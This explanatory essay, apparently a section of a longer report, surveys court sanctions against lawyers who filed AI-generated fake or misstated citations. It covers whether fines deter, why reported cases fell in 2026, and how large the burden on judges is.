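*Withers* was a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that the judge called it "an unusual scenario" because lawyers for both sides had misused AI in much the same way. The fines were small, according to Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026), but both clients lost their lawyers. In the New York case, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the money went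 to the lawyers who had found the false citations.

Most of the largest sums that courts order lawyers to pay are now for legal fees. In *Heimkes*, an Alabama case that UIC Law Library describes, a lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 for the time his opponents spent on his fabrications. The judge also recommended that the state bar find him incompetent to practise. Fee awards give opponents a reason to check citations, and courts have started to penalise lawyers who don't. The ethics blogger Currier quotes a report that judges in at least two cases refused fees or other relief to lawyers who had failed to point out the other side's AI errors.

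Some lawyers also risk their licences. Daily Journal's *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations* (2026) reported disciplinary charges in California in April. In August a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

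Prominent cases like these can't show the typical penalty. The maximum has risen a great deal since 2023, but many courts remain lenient, and some still give only a warning. The Fifth Circuit's fine in *Fletcher* was $2,500, half the amount in *Mata*. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course and write procedures for her firm (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026)). In August, Judge Choe-Groves (2026), sitting in Delaware, did not sanction a lawyer who had shown that he understood the gravity of his mistake.

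The lawyer's behaviour after the fabrication is found explains much of the difference. The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) is the clearest example. An unlicensed law graduate at Mike Sethi's immigration firm had written the briefs, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases. When his colleague William Rounds noticed two citations that did not lead to any case, Sethi told the court they were typing errors and offered to replace "Eduardo v. Garland" with *Udo v. Garland* and "Lay v. Holder" with *Lai v. Holder*.

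Both replacements are real, but neither supports the point for which the brief cited the fake. One passage in the brief said that courts should not discount affidavits from absent witnesses. *Lai* doesn't mention affidavits, so Sethi also asked to change "affidavits" to "corroboration," but *Lai* didn't support the revised sentence either. The court also found "Eduardo," with the same citation, in a brief that Sethi had filed for another client.

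At oral argument, Rounds repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI before conceding it was possible. Toohey reported in *Orange County immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors* that the fines were modest, but the suspension was substantial. The Ninth Circuit said the two men might have received a lighter penalty if they had promptly admitted the error and apologized, and the Fifth Circuit told the lawyer in *Fletcher* much the same.

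Rewarding honesty gets false authorities corrected sooner, which limits their spread. But it mainly discourages lawyers from lying once a false citation is found, and does less to make them read the cases before filing.

### Whether penalties deter

Willison hoped the publicity around *Mata* would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but two years later he called that assumption naive. Steptoe observes that modest fines and embarrassing orders did not slow the spread, and Bush treated the continuing cases as proof that small fines were inadequate.

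The continuing sanctions orders show only that fines failed to deter the lawyers who were sanctioned. Other lawyers may have read about *Mata* and checked their briefs, and a brief with no false citations doesn't lead to a sanctions order. Growing AI use could also have hidden any benefit from the fines, as it could have with court rules.

A simple calculation shows why a small fine might do little. Let q be the chance that a draft contains a false authority, d the chance that someone catches it after filing, and S the penalty. A lawyer who cared only about money would check the citations if

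cost of checking < q × d × S

Suppose checking takes three hours that the lawyer could bill at $200 each, q is 10% and d is 20%. A $5,000 fine then has an expected cost of $100, while checking costs $600. The fine would have to exceed $30,000 to make checking worthwhile, or $15,000 if the chance of detection doubled. This calculation uses invented numbers and leaves out professional conscience and the embarrassment of a published opinion, which may hurt more than the fine. It shows that better detection can be as useful as bigger penalties. Neither would make checking seem worthwhile to a lawyer like Schwartz, who didn't know that ChatGPT could invent cases and so would have put q at zero.

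Earlier discipline also failed to stop some of the worst offenders. In June 2025 a magistrate judge sanctioned Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher*, for acting recklessly in another case. He ordered no payment but warned that similar conduct would probably lead to one. About three months later she filed the brief that led to the $2,500 fine. One of the lawyers in *Whiting* was still briefing the appeals when a federal trial court suspended him for five years for lying to it. These examples include only lawyers whom discipline visibly failed to change, so they don't show how most lawyers respond to it.

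Courts imposed several of the heaviest penalties in March 2026, including those in *Whiting*, *Couvrette* and *Heimkes*, and the count fell in the next quarter. News of those penalties can't explain much of that first drop, because the decisions of April to June mostly concerned briefs that lawyers had already filed by March, though it may have contributed to later drops. Earlier penalties, such as the removal in *Johnson v. Dunn*, could have had a deterrent effect by then.

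Comparing lawyers with people who have no lawyer, who account for most of the known cases, would test whether fear of penalties or better software caused the fall. People without lawyers have no licence to lose and little reason to follow news about lawyers' discipline, so if fear caused the fall, cases involving lawyers should have dropped more than theirs. If better software caused it, cases should have fallen in both groups. Charlotin's downloadable data include the date and the type of filer, so the comparison would be easy to make.

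### Other explanations for the fall

Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall in cases. "Hallucinations are mostly a technical issue," he told Robert. This is plausible, although in the Princeton experiment GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o. Both could be right if the improvement came from better search tools, which that experiment apparently didn't use. If AI use kept growing in 2026, the error rate per AI-assisted filing must have fallen faster than the number of cases.

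More checking before filing could also lower the count, but checks by opponents and judges raise it, because they expose errors that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. There are signs of more such checks. In a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the judge's chambers reviewed a motion from November 2025 and found eight misused or misquoted authorities. The judge then waited to see whether the other side would file false citations too. It didn't, but it flagged only one faulty quotation. If checks like this became more common during 2026, false citations fell by more than the count shows.

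Judges may also be writing less about invented cases, which were a novelty in 2023 and are now familiar. Charlotin excludes passing references, so an invented case that a judge mentions in only one sentence may go uncounted. People may be sending him fewer cases because he gives fewer interviews now than the four or five a week he gave in the database's first six months. Nobody has measured either effect.

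The least reassuring possibility is that the errors have shifted from invented cases to misstated real ones, which are harder to see.

### False rulings from real cases

*Fletcher* supports this concern. Hersh was appealing a sanctions order against a colleague, and her reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Fifteen of the quotations were attributed to real opinions, and the other to an opponent's brief. Hersh also wrote that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* had reversed a sanctions award, when it had affirmed one. The court's list of errors includes no invented case, so an existence check would have passed every case on it.

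Hersh said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and named several legal websites, which raised the possibility that the errors had spread from those sites. Because a faulty public summary could mislead other lawyers, the court checked the summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw. It found none of the false quotations there, and Elrod concluded that Hersh had used AI to write much or all of the brief. Few courts have gone to this much trouble to trace a false authority to its source.

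Judge Elrod says that false statements about real cases are now a common form of the problem, but this is her impression and she gives no figures. Demir counted 933 matters involving a misused real authority, out of 2,203, which shows that such errors are common. The count doesn't show that they have become more common, because it combines every year, and even *Mata* had seven misrepresented cases. Comparing the categories quarter by quarter would test for a change. If fabricated cases fell during 2026 while misused ones held steady, that would be good evidence of a shift.

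Such a test could still underestimate the shift, because courts find misused cases less often than fabricated ones. For that reason, the language columnist Bryan Garner calls *Mata* "the easy case," and the Ninth Circuit thought inaccuracies might be more dangerous than fabrications in the long run.

*Leiske v. Kidd* shows how a false holding can survive even after an opponent finds it. The case, in Delaware's Court of Chancery, concerned the advance payment of legal fees. Richard Rollo's brief for the plaintiffs, filed on January 22, 2026, contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The defendants pointed them out five days later. The next day Rollo admitted that he had used AI without checking its citations, and he filed a corrected brief.

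The corrected brief removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who run companies almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company's. Vice Chancellor Will wrote in *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026) that this idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to find, because a text search would no longer expose it.

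Rollo then insisted that his authorities were real and supported his arguments. He also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will replied that there is "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer submits false citations. She had already ruled for Rollo's clients on the underlying dispute in February, so the false authorities did not lose them the case.

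Expertise in AI didn't prevent this. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of a Perplexity search product when he used it on the brief. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court fined him $2,500 in November but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

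### How large the problem is

Charlotin does not think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. His opinion deserves some weight because he also sells an automated reference checker and would benefit if people were more alarmed. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from Clio, which sells software to lawyers, puts the number at about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. This comparison makes the problem look rarer than it is, because many lawsuits end without anyone filing a brief that cites case law, and the 955 include only the errors that someone caught.

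Judges who have handled these cases describe them as a serious burden. In *Whiting*, the court had to verify every citation before choosing a penalty. "To call these consolidated appeals a burden would be an understatement," Bush wrote. Bloomberg Government reported that the cases were taking judges' time from more pressing matters when a shortage of federal judges had already caused backlogs. Pfefferkorn told the outlet that the problem was "metastasizing in size," though that was before the count began to fall.

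Both views can be right, because the cases are rare but burdensome. Even at the peak, Charlotin recorded about five decisions a day from courts worldwide. A single case can take weeks of a judge's time and cost the opposing party tens of thousands of dollars.

Neither the count nor the judges' complaints include errors that nobody found, and the fake cases in *LNU* nearly went unnoticed. The government's lawyers had not mentioned them in their brief, and both sides then asked the court to decide the appeal without a hearing. The court refused, and Rounds discovered the fakes only because he had to prepare for oral argument. His clients won the appeal.
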